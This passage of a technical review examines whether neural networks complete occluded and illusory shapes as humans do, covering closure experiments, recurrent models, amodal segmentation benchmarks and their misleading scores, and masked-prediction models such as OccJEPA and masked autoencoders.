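| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained on captioned images | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The second conclusion is safer because it is based on comparing networks on the same pictures. The first is based on comparing two kinds of damage that differed in severity. By the researchers' measures, their type of smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape, so a network that used both cues equally might still do worse after the shuffle. The older claim also still holds in a weaker form, since smoothing impaired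 every network they tested more than it impaired people.

The 3-by-3 shuffle is the most useful result for occlusion. People kept nearly all their accuracy when the picture was in nine misplaced pieces, and even the basic ResNet-50 kept 83 percent. Neither needed an intact outline to name most of these objects, so a network that correctly labels a half-hidden object has not necessarily restored its outline. Whether the useful fragments are patches of texture or pieces of shape matters little for this argument.

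### Do networks use illusory contours?

Baker and colleagues tested for completion more directly, using "fat" and "thin" Kanizsa squares. Four partial discs mark the corners of an illusory square, and turning the discs slightly makes its sides bulge outwards or curve inwards. People find it much easier to tell the two shapes apart by the illusory sides than by the angles of the discs. A network could tell them apart from the discs alone, so its accuracy can't show whether it represents the sides.

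The researchers therefore looked for the pixels that influenced the answer. They retrained only the final step of AlexNet to separate fat figures from thin ones, using 22,000 pictures in which real lines joined the discs. They then added random noise to test figures until the network was right about 75 percent of the time, and ran 100,000 trials. In some trials, the noise by chance darkened pixels where a bulging side would run. If "fat" answers were more common in those trials, that region influenced the decision.

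Both the lines and the discs influenced AlexNet's answers when real lines were present, but only the discs did when the lines were absent. An earlier experiment used the same method on people and found that the empty region between the discs also influenced their answers, for both illusory squares and partly covered ones. AlexNet could have learned to use that region, because the pictures it was trained on had useful lines there.

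This is fairly good evidence that AlexNet solved the task without illusory contours, but it concerns one old network and modal completion. Baker and colleagues allow that networks might complete objects behind occluders and still not complete illusory figures. That would be another difference from people in their view, because they hold that a single mechanism does both in human vision. (Philip Kellman, who proposed the identity hypothesis with Shipley, is one of them.)

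### Closure in internal representations

In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019) object that Baker's method finds which places in the image influence the network, while filling-in should show up in the network's internal representations. Citing Rensink and Enns, they add that filling-in need not look like a line drawn across the gap.

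Closure is the tendency to group separate elements into one complete figure. Kim and colleagues tested it with the three corners of a triangle, leaving out at least half of each side. In the aligned version, the corners pointed the right way to form a triangle. In the disordered version, each was turned out of place. They defined

Closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete)

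using the cosine similarity of activations, mostly in the second-to-last layer of Inception, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Aligned corners share more pixels with a complete triangle than disordered ones do, so the researchers always compared them with a complete triangle at a different angle and position.

The trained network showed closure, and the effect grew as more of each side became visible, as it does in people. The same design showed no closure when trained on white noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels. It showed a weaker effect when trained on normal photographs with random labels, or when not trained at all. Meaningful labels therefore strengthen closure, but some closure arises without them.

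The untrained network has learned nothing about triangles, so part of its score probably reflects how convolutional filters respond to edges that line up, which is a reason to be cautious about the measure. The test figures also contain no occluder or hidden parts. A positive score suggests that the activations reflect how the corners are arranged, but it does not show that they represent the missing sides. It is also compatible with Baker's result, because a network could respond to the arrangement of the discs and still classify the shapes as fat or thin from the discs' angles.

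Zhang and colleagues repeated the triangle test on nine convolutional networks and added a second measure. They began with two pictures that each showed two fragments of a square, with different fragments in each picture. They then added the same two further fragments to both, which completed an aligned square in one picture and left the other disordered. For an observer who sees the square as a whole, the additions should make the pictures easier to tell apart, even though they are identical in both. The score is

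(D_four − D_two) / (D_four + D_two)

where D is the distance between the activations for the two pictures, with four or two fragments in each. A positive score counts as closure. They used both measures on plain line corners and on Kanizsa figures.

| Network | Triangle, line corners | Triangle, Kanizsa discs | Square, line corners | Square, Kanizsa discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | yes | weak | yes | yes |
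| DenseNet-121 | weak | weak | yes | yes |
| Inception V3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| ResNet-50 | no | no | yes | yes |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | yes | weak | no | no |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that VGG16 and DenseNet-121 show closure, while the other networks vary. However, ResNet-50 and SqueezeNet rank in opposite orders on the two measures, so at least one measure must depend on something besides closure. VGG16's highest average score on the Kanizsa squares was only 0.034 out of a maximum of 1. VGG16 is also the network that treated occluded squares differently from whole ones in every layer of the notched-square test, so its closure with line fragments evidently doesn't carry over to occlusion.

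The scores were generally higher for line corners than for Kanizsa figures, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be better at amodal than modal completion. This depends on counting the line corners as amodal completion, which is doubtful because no occluder covers the gaps.

Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks Trained with Object Recognition*, tried to turn a network's activations back into a picture. They adjusted an image until it produced the same activations as an illusory figure, holding fixed the pixels of the elements that induce the illusion. With early layers of several trained convolutional networks, the illusory shape appeared in the image. It did not appear with untrained networks or control figures, so it is less likely to be a side effect of the method. Kobayashi and Nishida conclude that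 the networks perceive illusory contours much as people do. Their result shows that the activations fit an image containing the shape, but the method doesn't test whether the shape affects the network's decisions, which was Baker's question.

Networks can at least learn to link separate edges. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) fine-tuned feedforward networks to detect contours made of separate edge elements, and the networks linked the elements much as people do. According to the Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, the networks did best after training on gently curved contours, the kind people detect most easily. Local completion needs a similar ability, but in this study all the elements to be linked were visible.

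### Recognition takes longer when objects are partly hidden

People can recognise objects when only small parts are visible. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018) showed people images of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles for 25 to 150 milliseconds, with only scattered patches visible. People chose the right category 80 percent of the time when about 35 percent of the object was visible, and 59 percent of the time when 10 percent was visible. Guessing would have been right 20 percent of the time. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's activations for whole objects. It was less accurate than people on partial objects whenever less than 40 percent was visible.

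In some trials, a burst of visual noise followed the picture. Researchers use this technique, called backward masking, to interrupt recurrent processing while leaving the first forward sweep mostly intact. Masking reduced accuracy for whole objects only at the shortest exposures, but it greatly reduced accuracy for partial objects at exposures up to about 100 milliseconds.

Rajaei, Mohsenzadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond core object recognition*, measured how much occluders delay object processing in the brain. They flashed pictures for 34 milliseconds and recorded the magnetic fields produced by the brains of 15 people. A classifier trained on these recordings could begin to tell which object a person had seen after 79 milliseconds if it was in full view, but only after 123 if an occluder hid 60 percent of it. Accuracy peaked at 139 milliseconds for objects in full view and at 199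 for occluded ones. When a mask followed an occluded object, accuracy no longer rose reliably above chance, but masking had no significant effect for objects in full view.

These experiments show that recognising a partly hidden object takes extra processing, some of it probably recurrent. They don't show what this processing achieves. The brain might be restoring the hidden part or combining weak evidence from the fragments. Rajaei and colleagues propose something closer to the second possibility, that visible features such as wheels or legs may activate stored knowledge about the object's category.

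Both groups found that recurrent connections helped networks too. Rajaei's recurrent network was about as accurate as people on occluded objects, while AlexNet fell well short. Tang and colleagues added a Hopfield network to one of AlexNet's last layers. A Hopfield network moves an incomplete pattern step by step towards a stored one, and this one stored the activations for whole objects. Accuracy on partial objects rose to 57 percent, but showing the network a mask after two steps cut it to 37 percent.

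A Hopfield network restores something missing, so this comes closer to completion than anything else in the two studies. But it restores a list of 4,096 features in a layer with no map of positions, so the list can become more like that of a whole chair without specifying where the hidden leg is.

### Real objects as occluders

The benefit of the Hopfield network also depended on the type of occlusion. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) covered photographs of five types of vehicle with animals, furniture and other objects, which hid 60 to 80 percent of the vehicle in most pictures. In a first check with plain masks, their Hopfield network raised accuracy from 40.9 to 46.8 percent. With real objects in front, it lowered accuracy from 48.6 to 46.0 percent. VGG16, which has no recurrence, did better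 at 62.6 percent, but it scored 94.7 percent on the same vehicles in full view.

The most accurate model, at 67.0 percent, detects visible parts, such as wheels and licence plates. Each part counts as a vote for a type of vehicle, depending on where it appears. The model doesn't restore the hidden parts. Accuracy under occlusion can therefore improve through better use of the visible parts, without any representation of the hidden ones.

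People scored 93.3 percent, but that figure leaves out more than a fifth of their answers. They typed the object's name freely, and the researchers excluded answers that matched none of the five types or more than one. If all of those counted as errors, human accuracy would be about 73 percent. The networks, however, had the easier task of choosing among five options. The gap between people and the best model is probably real, but the experiment doesn't measure its size well.

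### Explaining away the occluder

A visible occluder can also help recognition. In Tang's experiments, people recognised objects better when a black surface partly covered them than when the same kind of patches appeared with nothing in front. Rajaei and colleagues measured a delay of about 60 milliseconds for occluded objects and compare it with a delay of about 100 milliseconds for objects with parts deleted, although the second figure comes from a different recording method.

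In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) tested how a network might benefit from the occluder. They made pictures in which one item, such as a bag or a pullover, covered 50 to 75 percent of another, and trained 23 network designs on them. At naming both items, a deep feedforward network nearly matched the best recurrent one. Accuracy depended mostly on the number of successive processing steps, whether from extra layers or from repeated use of the same layers. This weakens the case that recognising occluded objects requires recurrence, although both Tang and Rajaei had allowed that a deeper feedforward network might do as well.

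Almost all the recurrent networks, however, named the hidden item more accurately when they had to name the occluder first than when they had to name only the hidden item. Naming the hidden item first did not help them name the occluder, which was fully visible. Kang and colleagues call the benefit of naming the occluder first "explaining away". Once a network has identified the occluder, it can attribute the odd edges and missing parts to the occluder rather than to the object behind.

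After one processing step, they then replaced the network's internal state with the state produced by a second picture, which had the same hidden item but a different occluder. The network became worse at naming the hidden item, especially when the swap involved its early layers. The swap made little difference in the corresponding test on the fully visible item. This result gives better evidence than the accuracy scores do that the network uses information about the occluder, though a mismatched state might also disrupt a hard judgement more than an easy one.

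Explaining away doesn't strictly need recurrence either. Feedforward networks that classified the occluder at an intermediate layer and the hidden object at a later one did better than networks that did so in the opposite order.

Kang and colleagues looked for the effect in people by showing them a single item before each occluded picture. Participants named the hidden item correctly 76.5 percent of the time after a preview of the occluder and 72.5 percent after a preview of something else. They also answered about 40 milliseconds sooner after seeing the occluder. Only 41 of the 182 online participants passed the quality checks. The benefit is consistent with explaining away, but the preview may have just made the occluder easier to ignore.

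Explaining away requires a representation of the occluder. If a network has registered that a bag covers the lower half of a pullover, it can stop counting the missing hem as evidence against "pullover" without representing the hem. Completion requires the same step, but the naming experiments don't show that the networks also represent the hidden parts.

### Training on occluded pictures

Baker and colleagues suggest that networks may fail to complete objects because their training photographs seldom show the object to be named partly hidden. Training on occluded pictures does improve recognition. In Kang's experiments, accuracy dropped by about 20 percent when networks trained only on whole items classified occluded ones. Networks trained only on heavily occluded items did better on whole items than on the occluded ones they had trained on.

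Networks could show this asymmetry without completing hidden shapes. Features that identify a pullover from a third of its surface can still be used when the whole pullover is visible, but features that depend on the whole pullover may be lost when part of it is hidden. Training with occlusion probably favours the first kind. This training also changed the networks' activations much more for occluded pictures than for whole ones, but that change could come from better use of visible fragments as easily as from completing the hidden shape.

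Coutinho, Merhab and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinspired CNNs for border completion in occluded images*, tried to build completion into a network trained only on whole images. They added four fixed filters, based on a mathematical model of how the visual cortex continues interrupted edges, to the front of a small network, LeNet5, and tested it on images covered by stripes or grids. The results were mixed. With diagonal stripes two pixels wide and four apart, accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.0 percent on handwritten digits but fell from 82.2 to 77.4 percent on clothing. Each filter adds up pixels along a short bar in one direction, which could bridge a narrow gap in an outline or just blur the stripes. The researchers compared the network only with plain LeNet5, so a version with ordinary blurring would be a useful control.

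Kang and colleagues also built Recon-Net, a network that explicitly restores the hidden part. It receives the occluded picture and a separate picture of the occluder, and produces an image of the whole object over five steps. A classifier never trained on occluded pictures did almost as well on these restored images as a classifier trained on occluded pictures did on the originals. In this case the gain does depend on a representation of the hidden part, because the classifier receives only the restored image.

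Even so, that representation may be generic. The component that draws the image was trained on whole items from just four categories. Recon-Net could identify a pullover from the visible fragments and draw a typical one, and the classifier would label it correctly whatever the hidden sleeve looked like. Recon-Net also got much worse when the hidden item could appear shifted or rotated, while ordinary classifiers still classified such pictures well, so naming a hidden item was evidently much easier than redrawing it.

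## Drawing the hidden part: segmentation and image-completion benchmarks

Engineers have worked for years on systems that redraw the hidden parts of objects, because robots and self-driving cars need to know how far partly covered things extend. Ao, Ke and Ehinger (2023), in *Image Amodal Completion*, describe two main tasks, along with the supporting one of working out which object is in front. In amodal segmentation, the system outputs a mask, meaning the set of pixels that the whole object would cover if nothing were in front of it. In appearance completion, it also generates the colours and textures of the hidden part. Many systems receive the object's visible mask as an input and only have to extend it. (Engineers call this the "modal" mask, which has nothing to do with illusory contours.)

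### Where the ground truth comes from

To score a system, researchers need to know the shape of the parts the photograph doesn't show. For COCOA, a set of everyday photographs, and KINS, a set of street scenes, human annotators drew the outlines they thought the hidden parts had. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, in *Amodal Ground Truth and Completion in the Wild*, object that such outlines are subjective. Agreement with these outlines is a reasonable measure of whether networks complete objects as people do, but it doesn't show that a system found the true shape. Annotators probably also favour smooth and typical shapes, which would raise the score of a system that does the same.

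A cheaper method is to paste one object over another, so the original picture shows what is hidden. Tai, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Anything, Even Occluded*, built about 300,000 pictures for a dataset called Amodal-LVIS, half of them with pasted occluders. To find objects that were whole to begin with, they compared their own completion model's output with the visible masks. If the model wrongly judged an object to be whole, the dataset would record a truncated outline as correct. A system trained only on occluded objects tended to predict occluded objects even when the prompt pointed to one in front, so they included each object both with and without its occluder.

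Zhan and colleagues instead used 3D scans of real rooms to make MP3D-Amodal, which pairs real photographs with full masks measured from the scans. To get a chair's full mask, they projected the scanned chair alone into a photograph taken in the same room. To get its visible mask, they projected everything in the room together, so that a bed in front of the chair would hide part of it. They kept objects whose full mask was more than 1.2 times as large as the visible one, and human annotators then removed cases spoiled by holes or noise in the scans.

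| Dataset | Source of the hidden shape | Objects | Partly hidden (%) | Average share hidden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOA | Annotators' guesses | 32,926 | 54.9 | 30.2 |
| KINS | Annotators' guesses | 188,085 | 54.3 | 42.2 |
| pix2gestalt | Overlays | 849,667 | 100 | 35.9 |
| Amodal-LVIS | Overlays | 399,398 | 50 | 34.5 |
| MP3D-Amodal | 3D scans | 2,968 | 100 | 41.1 |

These figures come from Tai and colleagues, and the last column averages only over partly hidden objects. The row for MP3D-Amodal describes their filtered version, which leaves out walls, floors and objects that are almost entirely hidden; the original has 12,724 objects. Drawings can also provide exact answers. *SemLayer* (2026) uses icons stored as vector graphics, in which every layer is complete even where another layer covers it.

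### Why headline scores mislead

The usual measure of a mask is intersection over union:

IoU = pixels in both the predicted and the true mask / pixels in either mask

Suppose an object covers 1,000 pixels, of which 300 are hidden. A system that returns only the visible mask scores 700/1,000 = 0.70 without completing anything. A system that also recovers half of the hidden part, and marks no pixels outside the object, scores 0.85. On the hidden region alone, the two systems score 0 and 0.5.

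Mistakes outside the object can even reverse the ranking. If the system that recovers half of the hidden part also marks 250 background pixels as part of the object, its whole-object score falls to 850/1,250 = 0.68, below that of the system that did nothing. A whole-object score is therefore a poor measure of completion unless it is compared with the score of the visible mask alone.

Zhan and colleagues tested two earlier systems without the occluder masks they depend on. Both systems could only return the visible part of each object, yet they scored 69.9 (IoU multiplied by 100) on whole objects in COCOA and almost zero on the hidden regions. Whole-object scores also hide differences between systems that do complete objects. *Learnable Shape Prototypes with Occlusion-Geometry-Guided Injection for Amodal Instance Segmentation* (Zhang, Wang and Ye, 2026) uses as baselines two earlier methods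 that, on KINS, are 0.7 points apart on whole objects and 5.1 points apart on hidden regions.

Scores for the hidden region can also be misleading if they leave out complete misses. The official score for SAIL-VOS, a set of video clips from a game engine, averages only the frames where a system's prediction overlaps the hidden part. Diffusion-VAS, a system based on a video generator, beats the newer OccJEPA 55.1 to 52.1 on this score. But Diffusion-VAS completely misses the hidden part in 27.5 percent of the frames that have one, compared with 16.1 percent for OccJEPA. *OccJEPA* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OccJEPA leads 43.7 to 40.0 when these misses count as zero.

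Cropping a picture can also reveal part of the answer. According to Zhang, Wang and Ye, researchers usually crop each COCOA picture to a box around the whole object, including the hidden part, so the edges of the crop show how far the object extends. For KINS, the crop normally surrounds only the visible part. Their system scored 7.4 points higher on hidden regions in KINS with ideal inputs than with realistic ones, and they attribute about 69 percent of that difference, or about 5 points, to the crop showing the object's true extent.

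Measures of appearance have a similar problem. A photograph seldom comes with a picture of the hidden part, so researchers have often compared the completed object with its visible part. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion*, point out that a system then gets a perfect score for returning its input unchanged. One older system often failed to produce any completion. Replacing its failures with the original input improved its score on LPIPS, a measure of perceptual difference where lower is better, from 0.450 to 0.153, but people judged only 16 percent of the resulting objects complete. Across systems, greater similarity to the visible input was associated with slightly lower human ratings of completeness.

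### Image generators and advice about size

The 2024 system pix2gestalt is now used mostly as a baseline. It adapts Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. Its developers fine-tuned the generator on overlays to draw a whole object from a picture and the object's visible mask. The full mask then comes from the drawing. The advantage is that the generator has already learned from a huge number of photographs what things look like.

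In *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, Yun and Yang (2026) argue that such generators still lack guidance about what is missing. Their system, AmodalCG, gets it from a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text. A small model first estimates whether much of the object is hidden. If so, GPT-4o describes the hidden part and proposes three boxes of increasing size that might contain the whole object. Stable Diffusion then fills in the hidden part inside the smallest box. If the new drawing touches the edge of the box, the system treats the object as still incomplete and tries the next size.

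The table gives whole-object IoU by the share of the object that is hidden. The last row is derived from the definition of IoU and gives the score for an accurate mask of only the visible part.

| Dataset and system | Under 20% hidden | 20–50% hidden | Over 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOA, pix2gestalt | 85.9 | 80.3 | 64.8 |
| COCOA, AmodalCG | 92.4 | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| MP3D-Amodal, pix2gestalt | 78.7 | 70.9 | 48.8 |
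| MP3D-Amodal, AmodalCG | 84.1 | 75.8 | 51.7 |
| Visible mask only | over 80 | 50–80 | under 50 |

On the easiest MP3D-Amodal objects, pix2gestalt does worse than a system that completes nothing. AmodalCG adds the visible mask to its answer, which protects it from this kind of loss and probably accounts for some of its lead. AmodalCG's scores on heavily hidden COCOA objects are good evidence of completion, because no visible mask could reach 75 on those objects, but the evidence from MP3D-Amodal is weaker.

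Yun and Yang also added the parts of their system one at a time. On COCOA, Stable Diffusion without guidance scored 74.8. Adding a single box from the language model raised the score to 85.6. The verbal description made no difference, and trying several boxes raised the score to 86.3. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the rough estimate of the object's size. Without a box to limit it, the generator tended to fill the occluder's whole area and add unrelated objects.

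The completed pictures are also easier to recognise. CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, classified 34.0 percent of partly hidden objects correctly without completion, 43.4 percent after pix2gestalt and 45.1 percent after AmodalCG. As with Recon-Net, this is weak evidence about the hidden shape. AmodalCG's instructions to the generator include the object's category, so the generator could draw a typical member of that category.

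### Stored shape prototypes

GRASP, built by Zhang, Wang and Ye, predicts a mask without generating a picture. It combines the visible mask with features from DINOv2, an image network whose weights stay frozen. Each image patch retrieves a weighted mixture from a memory of 128 prototypes, which are lists of numbers learned during training, and a decoder turns the result into the predicted mask.

A gate controls how much the prototypes change each patch:

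gate = σ(αd + β)

Here d is the patch's distance from the edge of the visible mask, divided by the image diagonal and negative inside the mask, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The gate is meant to leave visible regions alone and use stored shapes deep behind the occluder. With the learned values α = 2.68 and β = 0.26, Zhang, Wang and Ye describe gate values of about 0.08 in visible interiors and 0.95 in deeply hidden areas. But the formula gives those values only when a patch is a full image diagonal from the mask edge. The averages they report range from 0.45 at the centre of the image to 0.79 at the corners, so the gate is much less selective in practice.

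With accurate visible masks, GRASP scored 62.6 on the hidden regions of KINS, 5 points more than the best earlier system that used the same inputs. It scored 55.2 on objects less than a quarter hidden, 70.6 on those between a quarter and half hidden, 64.6 on those between half and three-quarters hidden, and 50.7 on those more than three-quarters hidden. The low score for the least hidden objects isn't surprising, since an error of a few pixels matters more when the hidden region is small.

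Zhang, Wang and Ye blocked the prototypes without retraining the network, which cut the overall score to 37.3. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the prototypes' contribution, because the later layers had been trained to use them. The score fell by 35 points for the least hidden objects and 9 for the most hidden, although stored shapes might seem most useful when little of the object is visible. Their explanation is that the network needs visible evidence to retrieve a suitable shape.

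They also argue that the prototypes must do more than extend the visible edges, because the benefit of using them rose from 7 to 26 points as the visible masks became more accurate. This doesn't seem decisive, since extending an edge also works better when the edge is in the right place. The system's errors are better evidence, such as a picture in which it completed fragments of a seated person by including part of the sofa. The researchers attribute such errors to a pull towards the nearest typical shape.

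### Treating an occluder as a mask

OccJEPA, from October 2026, makes the link with masked prediction explicit. It builds on V-JEPA 2.1, a video model with an encoder and a predictor. During V-JEPA 2.1's original training, the encoder turned the visible parts of a clip into features, and the predictor estimated the features of large blocks that the researchers had withheld. The training minimised the difference between this estimate and the features that a slowly updated copy of the encoder computed from the whole clip, so the model never had to reconstruct the missing pixels.

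Users normally discard the predictor after training. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues kept it and changed what it has to fill in:

1. They crop 24 frames around the object and divide them into 3,072 small blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels in two frames.
2. They drop every block in which the visible mask covers less than a quarter of the pixels. This removes the occluder and the background along with the hidden part.
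3. The predictor estimates features for the dropped blocks from the object's visible blocks.
4. A small decoder combines these estimates with the features of the full clip and draws the whole object's mask.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because the original training rewarded the predictor for estimating whatever the clip showed at a withheld place, even an occluder. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues reason that the occluder becomes hard to predict when the input contains only the object. The best guess is then whatever usually appears next to such an object, which is more of the object where its shape is likely to continue and background elsewhere.

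They fine-tuned the predictor, and a small set of weights added to the encoder, on clips with known full masks. The table shows IoU on the hidden region in SAIL-VOS, counting misses as zero.

| Share hidden | OccJEPA | Same system, predictor trained from scratch | Same system, no predictor | Diffusion-VAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 30.9 | 24.0 | 22.7 | 43.3 |
| 10–20% | 50.7 | 40.8 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
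| 20–30% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 39.1 | 45.1 |
| 30–40% | 54.4 | 46.4 | 43.4 | 48.1 |
| 40–50% | 51.8 | 45.8 | 42.8 | 44.9 |
| 50–60% | 48.0 | 42.0 | 38.3 | 40.1 |
| 60–100% | 39.7 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 30.6 |

Diffusion-VAS does better when only a very small part of the object is hidden, since OccJEPA's blocks are too coarse for fine edges. OccJEPA does better once more than a fifth of the object is hidden, and it is about 32 times faster per frame. A simple geometric baseline, drawing the tightest convex outline around the visible part, scores 20.8 on hidden regions overall, so OccJEPA's 43.7 can't be due to that kind of rule alone.

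TAO-Amodal is a set of real videos annotated with boxes instead of outlines. When less than a quarter of the object was visible, OccJEPA's box was acceptable in 41.5 percent of frames, compared with 24.5 percent for Diffusion-VAS. But without its predictor, OccJEPA reached 45.8 percent. The predictor therefore doesn't explain OccJEPA's lead on the most heavily hidden objects, although there were only 583 such frames.

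### Features, training or typical shapes

OccJEPA gives the clearest evidence about where a hidden shape comes from, because its predictor was tested with both pretrained and random starting weights. Over all the hidden regions in SAIL-VOS, adding the pretrained predictor improved the system's score by 8.5 points, while adding an identical predictor that started from random weights improved it by only 2.2. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from what the predictor had learned from videos without any labels for hidden parts. VideoMAE, which learns by predicting missing pixels, gained a similar amount from its own pretrained decoder, so the benefit isn't specific to the JEPA method.

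However, the pretrained predictor barely completed objects before fine-tuning. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked whether its features for a hidden block were closer to those of the object's visible blocks than to those of the background. This was true of 11.4 percent of hidden blocks before fine-tuning and 66.5 percent afterwards. Only 3.6 percent of background blocks passed the same test in the tuned system, so it had not spread the object everywhere. When the predictor started from random weights, only 6.6 percent of hidden blocks passed using its features, and most of the completion happened in the encoder instead. So pretraining gave the predictor a good starting point, but it learned to complete occluded objects from the labelled masks.

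In *The JEPA Predictor*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) got much more from frozen predictors. They attached the predictor of I-JEPA, a related model for still images, to CLIP through a simple linear map. With much of each picture masked, accuracy at naming dog breeds rose from 15.9 to 52.1 percent. The two results are compatible, since features can be good enough to identify a breed but not to trace the dog's outline. Masking also differs from putting an object in front, because a mask adds no misleading edges or textures.

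Other systems keep the main network frozen and train a decoder on top. Zhan and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion, whose frozen features scored 71.1 on COCOA's hidden regions, compared with 66.4 for a standard image encoder in the same design. Tai and colleagues froze the encoder of a network trained to segment visible objects and tuned only the part that draws masks. The resulting system beat an earlier one built for amodal segmentation.

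Full fine-tuning may improve results. *Foreseeing the Invisible* (2026) reports 66.7 on the hidden regions of KINS for a fully fine-tuned DINOv3, compared with 62.6 for GRASP, which uses a frozen DINOv2. The fine-tuned network scored higher even though it didn't receive the visible mask. The paper credits full fine-tuning, but the two systems also differ in the pretrained network, the decoder and the way they mark the target, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

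Good results with frozen features don't prove that the features contain the hidden shape. The decoder is in effect a large probe (GRASP's has 15 million trainable weights), and it has learned from thousands of full masks how objects usually continue. Zhang, Wang and Ye also trained a linear probe on GRASP's features, but it predicted each patch's distance from the edge of the visible mask, which is a property of the visible part. A useful control would be to train the same decoder on features from an untrained network, as researchers do with ordinary probes.

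The system that Zhan and colleagues built on Stable Diffusion scored 71.6 on hidden regions in COCOA but only 38.5 on MP3D-Amodal, a dataset with many kinds of object that COCOA lacks. Adding just 1,283 objects from MP3D-Amodal to the training data raised its MP3D-Amodal score to 53.7. Their other system, which doesn't use Stable Diffusion, improved only from 27.5 to 29.6 with the same extra examples. Stable Diffusion's frozen features therefore seem to contain information relevant to hidden shapes, but the decoder still has to learn how to use it for each kind of scene.

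Much of the success plausibly still comes from knowing the typical shape of each category. A car's hidden wheel is usually in the expected place, so a system that always drew the average car would do well on KINS. To rule this out, a benchmark would need unusual objects whose visible parts reveal how the hidden part differs from the typical shape, such as the square with three knobs. Minimal pairs of such objects would also show whether the system relies only on local completion.

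In video, a system may not need to infer the shape, because another frame may show the part that is now hidden. *REVEAL* (Tran, Bounsavy and Le, 2026) deliberately uses this by estimating how each pixel moves and carrying the visible mask from the previous frame into the current one. OccJEPA also receives 24 frames at once, so some of its success could come from combining views. Combining views would still require the system to relate information across time, but it is a different ability from inferring a shape that never appears.

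### Scenes with several valid completions

The visible part of a scene doesn't always determine what the hidden part looks like. Fan and colleagues give the example of a cat that is partly hidden by a sofa and could be asleep, sitting up or stretching. Their system uses a language model to generate several descriptions of the hidden part, each with a confidence, and draws the most likely one unless the user wants alternatives. Generators can also produce different completions from different random noise. When researchers used the true mask to pick the best of three attempts by Diffusion-VAS, its official hidden-region score on SAIL-VOS rose from 55.1 to 59.7. A real user wouldn't have the true mask, so the increase mainly shows how much the attempts vary.

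Benchmarks that provide only one correct mask per object, such as COCOA and MP3D-Amodal, penalise good answers that differ from that mask and can also reward impossible ones. Suppose a person's hidden arm is equally likely to be raised or lowered, and the two positions don't overlap. A system that always draws a raised arm gets an IoU of 1 on the hidden region half of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. A system that draws both arms gets 0.5 every time, because only half of the pixels it adds are correct. The two systems have the same average IoU, even though the first makes a sensible guess and the second gives the person an extra arm.

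## Masked autoencoders filling gaps in lines and shapes

A masked autoencoder learns to fill gaps in photographs without any labels for hidden parts. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, train it as follows:

1. They cut a photograph into square patches and remove 75 percent of them at random.
2. An encoder, which is a vision transformer, processes only the patches that remain.
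3. A smaller decoder receives the encoded patches and a "mask token" for each missing one. Every mask token is the same learned list of numbers, plus the position of its patch.
4. The decoder predicts the pixels of the missing patches. Training minimises the mean squared error between these pixels and the original ones.

After training, users normally discard the decoder and keep the encoder for tasks such as recognition. For research on completion, however, the decoder is the useful part, because it outputs an image of the network's prediction for the gap. Researchers can look at this image instead of inferring completion from distances between activations, as they have to with a classifier.

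Kaiming He and colleagues remove so many patches because a network could fill a few small gaps by copying from neighbouring patches. They write that the predictions fit whole objects and scenes in a way that extending lines or textures could not. They base this on how the reconstructed photographs look and do not test what the predictions depend on.

Training on squared error can also make a model's drawing faint or blurred when the contents of a gap are uncertain. Suppose a missing pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). Predicting either one gives an average squared error of 0.5, but predicting mid-grey gives 0.25. In general, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible contents, weighted by their probability. A faint arm in the gap may therefore be an average of an arm and no arm.

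### Changing only the distant parts

In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested masked autoencoders on simple artificial figures. They first masked the middle of a line. The network generally drew a coherent line through the gap when the two visible pieces were aligned, but often drew a diffuse or displaced mark when one piece was shifted sideways. Local completion is enough to explain this result, so they also made sets of figures in which the visible pixels near the gap stayed the same and only more distant parts changed.

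In one set, dots formed a mirror-symmetric arrangement. The researchers masked one dot and moved its mirror partner along the axis of symmetry by 6 or 12 pixels in either direction. The dot the network drew in the gap moved with the partner. The drawn dot became fainter when they removed the partner or disrupted the symmetry of the other dots. The effect of the other dots suggests that the network did not simply copy the partner to the mirrored position.

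Another set used contours made of separate segments. The researchers masked one segment, kept its two neighbours fixed and rotated five more distant segments by 15 to 90 degrees. The network drew a more coherent segment when all the visible ones were aligned, and a weaker or more diffuse one after several of the rotations.

Li and colleagues also cut up to 12 openings into an irregular outline, far from a masked gap 96 pixels long. The network still drew the missing stretch, which did not steadily weaken as the number of openings rose. They acknowledge that this test doesn't isolate a preference for closed shapes, since each opening also removes some of the visible contour.

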